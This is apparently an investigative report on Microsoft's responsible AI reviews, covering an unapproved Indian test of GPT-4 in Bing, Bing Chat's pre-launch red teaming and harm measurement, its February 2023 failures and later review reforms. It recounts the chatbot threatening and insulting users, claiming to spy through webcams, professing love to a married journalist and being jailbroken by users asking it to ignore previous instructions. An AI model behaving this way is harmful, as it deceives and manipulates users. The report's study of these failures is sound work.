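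A Microsoft lawyer cross-examined a witness at the trial, and Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, testified. As co-leader of the Responsible AI Council, Scott would have been a good person to ask about the Indian test, but the testimony GeekWire highlighted concerned a 2018 email he wrote about OpenAI's donors. No court exhibit about the test, or sworn account of it by a Microsoft employee, appears to have become public.

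This gap exists because Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and had more reason to ask what Altman hid from his directors than which Microsoft manager approved the test.

### Was the model GPT-4 or an early ChatGPT?

The model tested in India was more likely GPT-4 than ChatGPT, since both Hagey and Microsoft, in its eventual confirmation, identified it as GPT-4. The *New Yorker* called it "an early version of ChatGPT" in the passage thezvi quoted, but thezvi described it as an early version of GPT-4, as did Madhyamam in its summary of the investigation.

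The *New Yorker* may have used ChatGPT as a familiar name for any OpenAI chatbot. ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot were also easy to confuse at the time. Arab News wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT using "the same technology" that Microsoft was using for Bing, and Microsoft called its own version Prometheus.

The difference affects how serious the missed review was. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, so a test of something similar in India would have given people access only slightly early. GPT-4 was a more capable model that OpenAI did not release until March 2023. Microsoft has confirmed that the joint board reviewed GPT-4, which suggests it crossed one of the capability thresholds. An early version might have lacked some of the finished model's abilities, but the board was responsible for checking that.

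It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 wrote the replies that users complained about. The complaints and the unapproved test both involved Bing in India in roughly the same months. But Microsoft had been testing chat features there for two years and may have used more than one model at once. The published conversations do not identify the model, so they cannot prove that GPT-4 produced these replies before the board had examined it.

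In its February 2023 statements, Microsoft described a feature based on "earlier models". That was probably true of the tests that began in 2020, but readers could easily have concluded that Indian users had never spoken to the new model. In its paper for the UK summit that October, Microsoft cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been through the joint review, but did not mention that people in India had used a version first.

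### How much did the missed review matter?

The strongest defence of the test is that it did little damage. Campbell herself saw no great danger in the model, and the two users on the forum reported rude and false replies rather than injuries. A company has to try a chatbot on ordinary people at some point, because employees and hired testers will not think of everything the public might type. It is better to start with a limited group than with everyone.

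But that is an argument for having a trial, and the board could have approved one. A review might have delayed the test by a few weeks or added conditions, such as a clearer warning to users or someone assigned to read complaints. Madhyamam's headline stressed that Indian users did not know they were testing GPT-4. They may have known they were talking to a chatbot, but they could not have known it used an unreleased model still waiting for a safety decision.

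Excusing a missed review because the model turned out to be fairly safe is also risky. Microsoft had set up the joint process partly to discover what a model could do. If a product team can skip the review whenever it expects a good result, the board will see only the models that already worry people. David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk, made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo at the trial. He said that if Musk's lawyers could prove the model had been released without a safety review, OpenAI's directors should not accept that, even if the model later proved safe.

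thezvi suggested that the test also had a lasting effect, by putting the idea of Sydney into the data used to train later models. The newsletter offered no evidence for this. The conversations that journalists published in February 2023 reached far more people and are a likelier source of anything later models learned about Sydney.

### Did Microsoft's own reviewers miss it too?

Microsoft's sensitive uses review was separate from the joint review, so missing the joint review does not prove that anyone bypassed ORA. ORA could have examined the Indian test, set conditions and let it go ahead while the joint board was still waiting for documents. It is equally possible that nobody reported the test to ORA. None of the journalists or witnesses who described the breach is known to have addressed this question, and most of them knew OpenAI much better than Microsoft.

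Aether's researchers had begun their rapid evaluation of GPT-4 that summer, but there is no sign that anyone asked them whether Bing could use it in India.

Microsoft has not published the Bing team's Impact Assessment, which would show who approved the project and whether the team thought it was a sensitive use. The assessment should also have listed India among the countries where people would use the system.

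The 2022 Standard also had a possible gap. It required an updated assessment for a new intended use or release stage, but did not explicitly require one for a new model inside an existing product. The Bing team had been testing a chat feature in India since 2020, so if it regarded GPT-4 as an improvement to that feature, it could have argued that the use and release stage had not changed. A careful reviewer should have rejected that argument, because a much more capable model can create new risks even if the product's purpose stays the same. There is no evidence that the team reasoned this way.

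It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's separate product review. In 2023 the company described it as a "subsequent" step, which should come after the joint board's review and before release. If the joint review was unfinished when the Indian test began, Microsoft must have done its own review out of order, postponed it or decided that a limited test did not count as a release. The last explanation would let product teams test a new model on real users without completing either review.

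Whatever ORA knew, the episode suggests that the joint board's authority depended on the companies' cooperation. The two companies had agreed to get the board's approval, but nothing seems to have physically prevented Microsoft from going ahead without it. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft evidently had enough access to GPT-4 to put it into Bing. Someone at Microsoft decided to go ahead while Scott and Nadella were pressing for fast releases. Neither Microsoft nor any published account has said who it was, or whether that person knew the board had not finished its work.

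## What review did Bing Chat receive before its public launch?

Microsoft tested Bing Chat for months before opening it to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Testers tried to make the underlying model and then the chatbot misbehave, researchers measured harmful replies, and engineers added filters and hidden instructions. It is unknown whether anyone outside the Bing team had to approve the launch. Microsoft has not published an Impact Assessment for the chatbot or any decision by ORA, or disclosed whether ORA treated the chatbot as a sensitive use.

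### Testing the model and the chatbot

The fullest account of this work is Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which the company last updated in April, two months after the launch. In late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4 with no extra safeguards in place. They tried to make it produce harmful responses to see what it could do and how people might misuse it.

Bing sent the model the user's message along with the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt" (instructions Microsoft had written to guide the model's behaviour), any of which could change the reply.

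Microsoft therefore also had a team from several disciplines carry out "numerous rounds" of red teaming on the chatbot before its limited release. In an August 2023 blog post, Microsoft said dozens of security and responsible AI experts took part.

Other testers used the chatbot as ordinary people might and "extensively probed" it for problems that could arise without bad intent, according to Microsoft's paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. This was sensible because most people who use a search engine are not trying to break it. But Microsoft has not published the number of testers, the length of their conversations or the faults they found, so it is hard to judge how realistic the tests were.

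### Measuring harmful replies

Red teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Microsoft developed measures for three problems: jailbreaks, in which a user gets the chatbot to ignore its rules; harmful content; and "ungrounded" content, meaning statements that the search results or other sources given to the model do not support. Natasha Crampton, the head of ORA, told Microsoft's interviewer that by November 2022 the company had worked out how to measure the main problems.

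Hanna Wallach, who led the work on harmful content, told Microsoft Research that her team wrote question templates with blanks. One template was for questions about how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person was wrong. The researchers could fill the blanks with different groups and objections to produce many questions, each aimed at a particular prejudice.

In the version that Microsoft described in April, a second program then played the user in simulated conversations with Bing. GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those its language experts used. The researchers revised the guidelines until GPT-4 mostly agreed with human labellers, and used GPT-4's labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content.

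This method let Microsoft test far more conversations than people could have read, and repeat the test whenever the product changed. Its main weakness is that it finds only the kinds of harm somebody has thought to look for. If a chatbot tells a married man that it loves him, the message contains no slur, threat or dangerous instruction, so a labeller looking for those things would probably pass it. Microsoft has not published its full list of harms, which may have included emotional manipulation.

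It is also unclear how much of this system existed on 7 February, because Microsoft called the version it described "updated". The company has not published any of Bing Chat's scores from before the launch, or the target scores that the Responsible AI Standard required teams to set. Wallach said there was "always the option to delay deployment" if safeguards were not enough, but she was speaking generally and did not say who could have delayed Bing Chat's launch.

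### Filters, instructions and a gradual release

Microsoft used several safeguards together, because each was likely to miss something. Filters checked users' messages and the chatbot's replies for harmful content. If they found any, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Microsoft used the metaprompt to instruct the model to base its answers on search results, and Bing added links so that users could check the answers.

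Microsoft knew the chatbot would still make things up. Its early evaluations suggested this happened more often with calculations, company earnings, exact dates and prices. It warned users that they were dealing with AI and advised them to check the sources.

As further safeguards, Microsoft admitted people gradually from a waiting list, required them to sign in and did not let child accounts join. Crampton said the company had expected new problems when it invited a small group to try the product, and had planned the release so that it could learn from them. A week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that it had to develop such a product with the public because "this can't be done solely in the lab".

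A gradual release limits the number of people a fault can hurt, but it also makes users part of the test, and Microsoft was already admitting people in more than 169 countries in the first week. How much the gradual release protected them depended on how quickly Microsoft would act on bad results, and the company had published no rule for when it would pause the release.

### Did ORA approve the launch?

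Microsoft named both ORA and Aether among the groups that helped develop Bing Chat "in line with" the Responsible AI Standard. CTech's *Bird's eye view* reports that Sarah Bird, Microsoft's responsible AI lead, was involved from the beginning. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes Brad Smith, who wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the possible harms together and that much of the work was "without precedent".

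These statements describe people helping to make the product safer, which is different from deciding whether it was safe enough to release. An ORA lawyer, for example, could have suggested a better warning without any say over the launch date. People who have spent months on a product may also find it harder to conclude it isn't ready.

An Impact Assessment for Bing Chat probably exists, because the Standard required one, but the evidence for it is indirect. In its UK paper, Microsoft listed the Impact Assessment among its general methods for finding harms, but described only red teaming when explaining how it had looked for harms in Bing Chat. *The new Bing* mentions an "internal review process", but the passage is about how the product presents privacy choices.

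There is even less evidence of a sensitive uses review. A general chatbot met the criteria in 2022, so the Bing team should have reported it, and ORA could then have set requirements for the launch. Microsoft has publicly described reviews of other generative products, such as Copilot for Security, and citing a review of Bing Chat would have helped it answer critics in February 2023. It did not mention one, which is a reason to doubt that a formal review took place, but a weak one because Microsoft publishes very few cases.

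Microsoft's UK paper also describes a joint review of GPT-4 with OpenAI and a separate Microsoft review of finished products. It does not date either review or state that Bing Chat passed the product review before 7 February. The joint board had reportedly not cleared the earlier test in India, so the two reviews may not both have been complete by then.

Microsoft's later article *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes "a new approach" that centralised how the company evaluated and approved product releases. If the approach was new, approval was presumably less centralised when Bing Chat launched. The decision may have rested with Bing's own managers and the executives above them, as the published Standard would have allowed for many products.

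| Step before the launch | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Red teaming of GPT-4 and Bing Chat | Microsoft has described it in several documents but has not published the results |
| Measurement of harmful content | Wallach and Microsoft have explained the method but have not given scores |
| Waiting list, sign-in and links to sources | Users could see these for themselves |
| Impact Assessment | The Standard required one, but Microsoft has not published it |
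| Sensitive uses review | None |
| Approval by ORA | None, though ORA helped with the product |
| Joint review of GPT-4 | Microsoft says it took place but has not given a date |

Regulators have also had trouble getting information about Bing. In May 2024 the European Commission legally required Microsoft to hand over internal documents and data about Bing's generative AI risks that the company had left out of an earlier response, according to the Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission was concerned about invented facts, deepfakes and attempts to mislead voters, rather than the 2023 launch. But its request shows that more than a year after the launch, Microsoft had internal material on the chatbot's risks that outsiders had not seen.

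### Employees' warnings and the hurry to launch

In April 2023, The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reported that ethicists and other Microsoft employees had raised concerns in writing around May 2022, well before the launch. They warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode "the factual foundation of modern society".

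That dates the warnings to around May 2022, slightly before Microsoft says it received GPT-4, so the employees may have been judging an earlier model. They also worried about gradual effects on society, which a red team can't easily test in a few months. A chatbot could pass every test for slurs and dangerous instructions and still make people less inclined to think for themselves.

Some people also argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave false information. Three people involved said that ethics experts working on the product could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used to train its models. Crampton replied that "key people" had access to the training data and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. Both accounts of access to the data could be true if Microsoft gave the information to some reviewers but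 not others.

Five current and former employees also told the newspaper that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow ORA's guidelines. This is the most direct criticism of ORA from inside the company in this period, but it is hard to assess because the employees were anonymous and the report does not identify a rule that the Bing team broke. Crampton said that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully", a general defence that does not address whether teams followed the rules.

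The few remaining members of the Ethics and Society team, whom Microsoft dismissed in March, joined daily meetings with the Bing team before the launch. Afterwards they recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its mistakes, or think it was human because it called itself "I" and used emojis. The emojis could have been noticed without a public trial. The team had access to the decision-makers, but either raised these concerns too late or failed to persuade them.

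There is good evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry. Satya Nadella decided over the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. Sources told The Verge that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the announcement up by a couple of weeks to counter Google's chatbot, Bard. If the limited release moved with it, testers lost those weeks at the end of testing, when the product was closest to its final form.

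In March 2023, after Bing Chat's launch, the Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He added that the first company to release a product would win in the long term, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. The email is the most striking evidence of haste, but it came too late to have influenced the launch. It shows that at least one executive still held this view after the chatbot's public failures.

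### OpenAI's advice to go more slowly

OpenAI also advised Microsoft to slow down, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023. OpenAI warned of the "perils of rushing to integrate" its technology without further training, as quoted in HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready*. The warning was about a then-unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Dixit's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023).

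Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* dates the warning to early 2023, at most about five weeks before the launch. OpenAI would have had to train the model further, and Microsoft would then have had to repeat its tests. Following the advice would therefore almost certainly have delayed the launch while Microsoft was trying to get ahead of Google.

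OpenAI knew the model better than anyone, so Microsoft should have given its advice a lot of weight. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a slower Bing launch, because ChatGPT was already competing for the same users. That interest didn't make the advice wrong, but it gave Microsoft's executives an easy reason to discount it.

According to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push*, OpenAI advised that Microsoft needed more time to deal with the chatbot's "inaccurate and bizarre responses". If that summary is accurate, people at both companies knew about the bizarre replies before the public saw them. The *Journal*'s own words, as HKCERT quoted them, are more general and could refer to any fault that further training might fix, so OpenAI may not have warned specifically about strange behaviour.

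### The first ten days

Within days, Bing Chat was making false claims and insulting and threatening users. It told journalists at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which it almost certainly could not do, and vowed revenge on a German student who had uncovered some of its hidden instructions, according to Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023). It told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was in love with the chatbot, as ITPro Today's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'* reported. It said it felt "betrayed and angry" when a user turned out to be a *Washington Post* journalist, according to Fortune (2023). It also called an Associated Press reporter ugly, short and overweight, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, as he told NPR in *Microsoft's new AI chatbot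 has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

### Which failures had Microsoft tested for?

Microsoft had expected some of the chatbot's problems. It had measured invented facts and built Bing Chat to link to its sources, although the chatbot still gave false answers. It had also tested for jailbreaks, but Wallach said early users could get around the metaprompt simply by asking Bing to ignore its previous instructions. That is one of the most obvious things to try, so either the testers missed it or Microsoft launched without an adequate fix.

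The hostile and romantic replies are harder to classify. Microsoft named three problems when it described its new measurements, and none of them obviously included a chatbot that became angry or possessive. Microsoft could have counted such replies as harmful content, but it has not said that it did.

Microsoft blamed long conversations, writing on 15 February that after 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft said the likely causes were that the model could become confused about which question it was answering and that it sometimes copied the user's tone.

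Both explanations fit the way Bing worked. GPT-4 writes by predicting what text should come next, based partly on the recent conversation. After twenty increasingly emotional exchanges, an emotional reply is a natural continuation. Microsoft's instruction to be polite was still there, but the model now had much more text that made a polite reply less likely. A tester who asked three questions about hotels and then started a new conversation would never have seen this.

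Microsoft seems to have tested too few long conversations because it thought of Bing Chat as a better way to search. Someone looking for a flight or a recipe usually stops after a few questions. Yusuf Mehdi, a senior Microsoft executive, told NPR that the company had not expected people to have hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot. In its blog post, Microsoft reported that a few sessions lasted two hours and said it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

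It is surprising that Microsoft overlooked this. In 2016 it had boasted of hours-long conversations with Zo. Bing Chat could converse much better than Zo, and Microsoft advertised a chat feature that could write jokes and poems. Its researchers also knew that harmful replies could depend on earlier messages, so they simulated whole conversations instead of single questions. They may simply have made the simulations too short.

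After the launch, Microsoft found that about 1% of chats contained 50 or more messages. At that rate, a million chats would include about 10,000 of that length, while a few hundred test conversations would include only a handful unless someone deliberately kept talking.

### How Microsoft limited conversations

After the failures became public, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said the company was considering limits on the length of conversations, according to SupplyChainBrain. On 17 February, ten days after the launch and two days after the blog post about long chats, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. The company announced the change in another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, explaining that most people found their answers within five turns.

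The limit was only a third of the length at which Microsoft said problems appeared. When a conversation reached the limit, Bing made the user start a new topic and cleared the earlier messages, so the model could not continue an argument from them. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and let users choose between more precise and more creative replies, according to a later company update. Microsoft intended to raise the limit further.

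Microsoft deserves credit for responding quickly, but the speed also weakens its defence, because counting turns and ending a conversation is much simpler than retraining a model. Microsoft could have launched with a limit of five turns and raised it as it gained confidence, with little inconvenience to people who wanted to search. It would have lost some of the attention that long conversations attracted, and it had described people's engagement with the chat feature as a success.

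### A weak review, or a new kind of failure?

Microsoft's defenders can argue that the review worked properly and missed a new kind of problem. The company spent months on testing, invented ways to measure open-ended conversations and involved its best responsible AI researchers. It released the product gradually because it expected surprises, then fixed the worst one within ten days. No company had put a model this capable into a search engine before, and the public will always try more things than a few dozen testers can.

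But the chatbot had given some hostile replies before its public launch. In November 2022, a user in India told it that a robot called Sophia was better and threatened to report the chatbot for rudeness. It replied that he was "irrelevant and doomed" and that nobody would listen to him, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. A customer service representative on Microsoft's forum did not seem to understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

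Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first said after the launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some examples, Semafor reported. If he was right, the warning never reached the people running Bing. That is still a failure of review, since the complaints were on Microsoft's own forum.

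Critics argue instead that Microsoft moved too fast for any review to matter. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant, criticised the chatbot's hasty development in the *New York Times*, as IT Brew's *Bing's off-the-rails Sydney chatbot shows limits of language models* (2023) reported. The earlier launch date, Nadella's push and OpenAI's rejected advice support this view, as does the lack of any sign that ORA or Aether had the authority to postpone the release.

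However, there is no public evidence that anyone at ORA or Aether asked for a delay. At Google, by contrast, two reviewers recommended blocking Bard, and the director of their group removed the recommendation from their report, two people told The New York Times. The director replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. The Times also reported written concerns at Microsoft, but no recommendation to block Bing Chat. Microsoft's reviewers may have thought it was ready, or nobody may have asked them whether it was.

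The best explanation combines both views. Microsoft's testing was serious, but it concentrated on misuse, offensive content and factual mistakes, and paid too little attention to long conversations. More time might have exposed the problem, especially if anyone had read the complaints from India, but Microsoft brought the announcement forward. The only known advice to wait came from OpenAI, which could not force Microsoft to follow it.

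## Did the Bing episode change how Microsoft reviews generative products?

Microsoft set up a separate release review for generative products in 2023, the same year as Bing Chat's public failures. By 2026 the review was handling nearly 2,500 cases a year. The failures probably influenced it, but Microsoft attributes most of the changes to new laws, public commitments and the spread of generative AI through its products. The only changes it has clearly traced to how people used Bing Chat were to the chatbot itself. None of the case studies in its annual reports ends with a review stopping a launch.

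### How the release review works

In 2023 Microsoft used the Responsible AI Standard to write requirements for generative AI. According to Microsoft's 2024 report, these requirements follow a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A team still starts with an Impact Assessment, and it must identify its product's risks, measure how often they occur and reduce them. If someone else trained the model, the team must also study the "available information" about what the model can and cannot do. That information may be limited, since ethics experts on the Bing project said they could not get answers about OpenAI's training data.

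The team then finds out how much checking its product needs. Under rules Microsoft updated in the year to June 2026, employees answer a few factual questions and software sends them the requirements that fit their answers. Microsoft's 2026 report does not list the questions, but a factual one, such as whether users can talk to the product about any topic, would be easier to answer than whether a chatbot might cause someone serious psychological injury. The answers still come from people who want to launch the product, and a wrong answer could leave a risky product with too little checking. Microsoft added quality controls to the process but has not said how often they catch mistakes.

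The risk level also determines who does the red teaming. The team that built a product generally tests it if it is not high-risk, and reviewers look at the results in a "launch readiness assessment", according to Microsoft's April 2025 submission to the Hiroshima reporting scheme. High-risk models and products go to the AI Red Team, a central group independent of the product teams. The group carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

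When Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in autumn 2025, it found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. The team made its filter stricter to reduce the chance of showing children in worrying situations, and accepted that the filter would also block some harmless pictures.

Before launch, senior experts examine the team's tests and safeguards. Microsoft's descriptions of their power vary. Microsoft wrote in its 2024 report that the experts could add "recommendations or requirements" and, if they found gaps, would work with the product team and its leaders to agree on what to do. *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* described a system for deciding how releases are "evaluated and approved". By 2026, Microsoft wrote that teams submitted cases "to receive guidance".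 Most likely, the experts can delay a product that fails a definite requirement, while executives settle disputes about anything vaguer.

The experts are not independent of those executives. In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Natasha Crampton wrote that she reported to Brad Smith, so Microsoft's IT department was probably wrong to claim that ORA reports directly to the board.

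After launch, teams must collect, sort and deal with complaints. When Microsoft confirms a fault in one AI service, it opens cases for other services that use similar models. In 2025 it wrote standard response plans for 13 kinds of incident. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions that year, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. This process is far better than the one during the Indian trial, when users' complaints stayed on a support forum and apparently never reached the executive in charge.

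However, the incident system may be better at catching attacks than harmful output from ordinary use. In its 2025 report, Microsoft wrote that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use and none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. Yet in early 2024, Shane Jones complained that Copilot Designer was producing disturbing pictures from harmless prompts. Microsoft evidently did not count this as an incident, so it might not count a chatbot's declaration of love as one either.

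### When does a product need both reviews?

A product goes through the release review because it uses generative AI, and through a sensitive uses review because of how it could affect people, whatever technology it uses. The release review checks a product against requirements that apply to many others, while the sensitive uses review ends in requirements written for that project, which often go further. For example, a conventional system that decides which patients get treatment first would need only the sensitive uses review, and an image generator for party invitations would probably need only the release review.

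Copilot Health, a chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records and data from wearable devices, needed both. ORA and the product team worried that it would answer before it had enough information. Someone who asks about a sore calf, for instance, may not mention a recent long flight, which could make a blood clot more likely. The team therefore designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, evaluated it before Microsoft offered it to selected American adults in May 2026.

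A new technology can now be enough to bring a product into the sensitive uses review. Copilot Cowork is an agent, software that carries out a task in several steps with some independence, and it can send emails and arrange meetings. Microsoft wrote that Cowork qualified for the review because of its agentic capabilities. The product team made it ask for permission before sending or changing anything, unless the user's original instructions had already given permission.

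Microsoft also reviewed Copilot Voice before launching it in October 2024. This is the most relevant case because Copilot Voice was a new feature of Microsoft Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat. ORA's specialists arranged for internal and external red teams to attack both the feature and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind it. They also helped design the later tests. One result was a check that blocks the chatbot's speech if it strays too far from the voices users can choose, to keep it from imitating a real person. Microsoft has published nothing comparable about a sensitive uses review of Bing Chat in 2023.

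### How many cases involve generative or agentic AI?

| Period | Release reviews of generative AI | Make-up of sensitive uses cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No figure | Nearly 70% generative |
| 2024 | Over 1,300 | 77% generative |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | Over 30% agentic; no generative share given |

Generative AI accounts for almost all the growth in sensitive uses cases between 2023 and 2024. It was involved in nearly 70% of the 300 cases in 2023, or a little over 200, and in 77% of the 396 cases employees submitted in 2024, or about 305. The number of cases that did not involve generative AI was about 90 in both years.

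The agentic share is harder to determine because the 2026 report gives it for two different totals. In a summary of the year's work, Microsoft wrote that 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative releases, or about 750, involved agentic AI. In an overview of trends and in its detailed account of the sensitive uses programme, it wrote that over 30% of the 450 or more sensitive uses cases, or at least 135, involved agentic AI. Both could be correct, but the figure for sensitive uses is more reliable because the detailed account of the release reviews gives no agentic share. Microsoft may have applied the 30% to the wrong total in the summary.

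The number of release reviews has grown faster than the number of people known to be available for them. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI in May 2023, 129 of them full-time, and more than 540 by April 2025, the latest figure it has given. Nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day, so the experts can't be examining most of them at length. That makes the sorting questions very important, because they determine which products get more attention.

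Microsoft said in its 2025 submission that it did not regard a rising number of sensitive uses cases as a sign of success. It expected the number to eventually level off or even fall.

### The rebuilt Standard and the Emerging Technologies programme

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild the Responsible AI Standard in the year before the 2026 report. The 2022 version set goals for an "AI system", while the new one has separate requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply, and teams add "scenario" requirements if, for example, the product is agentic or uses one of the most capable models. Replacing the 2022 version took about four years, but Microsoft can now update one scenario without rewriting the whole Standard, which should help it keep up with new products.

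The new Standard is also the first to have a chapter on AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies. Before using one, a team must check whether the use is sensitive or restricted, and a restricted use cannot go ahead. The team must also record any remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. A record of who accepted a risk and why would have been useful after the Indian trial, but the chapter does not apply to products that Microsoft develops itself.

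Microsoft had already started to close another gap from that trial, in the review of new models added to existing products. By 2024, teams were submitting more and more of these upgrades for release review. A team that replaced Bing's model with GPT-4 today would find it much harder to argue that nothing important had changed.

The Emerging Technologies programme deals with risks that the rules do not yet cover. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that ORA had launched it in 2025 to study new capabilities, such as chatbots that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. But according to Microsoft's 2025 report, an ORA team with "Emerging Technologies" in its name was already drafting guidance on audio, image editing and agents in 2024. ORA probably gave existing work a more formal structure in 2025.

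The programme resembles Aether's Laser studies, but ORA writes the company's rules, so its early guidance can become a requirement in the Standard.

### Would the Sensitive Interactions Policy have caught Bing Chat's behaviour?

The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one of the new scenarios in the Standard, covers the social and emotional risks of talking to AI. Teams must use techniques that prevent human-like behaviour and set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement". Young people get extra protection. In Microsoft's consumer products, the safeguards include hidden instructions, filters, prepared responses to users who mention suicide, and parental controls.

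The policy closely describes Bing Chat's strangest failures. It covers encouraging emotional entanglement, as Bing Chat did when it told a married man it loved him, and behaving like a person, as it did when it said it felt "betrayed and angry." Under the new policy, a reviewer who shared the Ethics and Society team's worry that users would mistake the chatbot for a human could cite a rule.

It is less certain that the policy would have applied to Bing Chat. Microsoft wrote that the policy covers interactions involving "open-ended conversation, memory, and personalization across sessions". Bing Chat had open-ended conversations, but in February 2023 it cleared the earlier messages when a user started a new topic. The policy would have covered the original Bing Chat if any one of the three features is enough, but not if a product needs all of them. The first reading makes more sense, since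 Bing Chat became possessive within a single conversation, although Microsoft has not published the full policy.

The policy also arrived about three years after the failures it seems to describe. In the meantime, Microsoft continued to promote Copilot as something to have an "engaging conversation" with. Microsoft's account of the 2024 review of Copilot Voice lists risks such as imitating people's voices and new ways around the safeguards, but not emotional attachment. The list is incomplete, but if Bing Chat had made attachment a standard concern for reviewers, Microsoft would probably have mentioned it when describing the review of a talking chatbot.

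Microsoft's stated reason for the policy is more recent. It wrote that people were increasingly using chatbots for personal advice, health questions and emotional support, and that some could become dependent on them. Its researchers had studied 37.5 million Copilot conversations to learn how people used the product. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025), which reported on the study, warned that chatbots can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm. Unlike Bing Chat's outbursts, these harms could come from a chatbot that is always warm and agreeable and says nothing a journalist would find alarming.

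### Which changes did Bing Chat cause?

Microsoft has linked two changes in Bing Chat to how people used it. It limited the length of conversations, and it let users choose between more creative and more precise replies, a change it attributed to feedback from pilot programmes. Neither was a change to how Microsoft reviewed its next product.

Preparing the chatbot for launch also contributed to Microsoft's testing methods. In March 2024 Microsoft offered customers a tool that works much like Hanna Wallach's tests for harmful replies, and wrote that its researchers had developed the method for the launch of its own Copilots. Microsoft would therefore have had this method even without Bing Chat's misbehavior.

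Microsoft gave a different reason for the central release review. It was adding Copilot to one product after another and wanted them all to meet the same standard. This is convincing, because many teams were suddenly using similar models with similar faults, and having each team work out its own tests would have wasted effort.

Several parts of the process also predate the failures. Microsoft set up the AI Red Team in 2018, and testers were probing GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. NIST published its framework in January 2023. On 2 February, five days before the launch, Smith wrote that AI advances Microsoft had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023, so the company already expected to have much more to review.

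Outside commitments and laws explain other changes. In July 2023 Microsoft and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Microsoft cited them when it expanded outside testing of highly capable models. The EU's AI Act led Microsoft to restrict more uses and add rules for developing models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) attributes the rebuilt Standard to changes in technology, use, risk and regulation, and does not mention Bing Chat.

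| Change | Microsoft's stated reason | Link to Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter conversations and a choice of styles, 2023 | Users' experience of Bing Chat | Direct |
| Generative AI requirements, 2023 | New risks from generative AI | Plausible, but not stated |
| Central release review | The spread of Copilot across products | Plausible, but not stated |
| Outside testing of highly capable models | White House commitments | None stated |
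| New restricted uses and model rules, 2024–25 | EU AI Act | None stated |
| Rebuilt Standard, 2025–26 | Agents, new risks and regulation | None stated |
| Sensitive Interactions Policy, 2025–26 | People relying on chatbots for support | Similar behaviour, but no stated link |

Bing Chat may have influenced Microsoft's review process even though Microsoft has not said so, because companies rarely advertise that an embarrassment forced them to change. Fortune (2023) reported that on 17 February 2023, the day Microsoft cut conversations to five turns, Crampton issued a statement about the benefits of introducing new technology with the right guardrails. In her May post, she described how Microsoft organised its responsible AI work and promised more staff, but mentioned the new Bing only as an example of a product with documents explaining it to users.

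The timing still suggests some influence. Microsoft wrote the 2023 requirements soon after its most prominent generative product had failed, and it said its release process reflected what it had learned over the previous year. Bing Chat's failure probably made it easier to persuade product teams that they needed a central review. But Microsoft would very likely have created one anyway, because it could not have put generative AI into so many products without some common way to check them.

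### Has a review stopped or delayed a major launch?

Microsoft's three annual reports contain no case study in which a review stopped a major launch or delayed it past its planned date. Copilot Voice, Copilot Health, Copilot Cowork and the MAI image models all reached users with safeguards.

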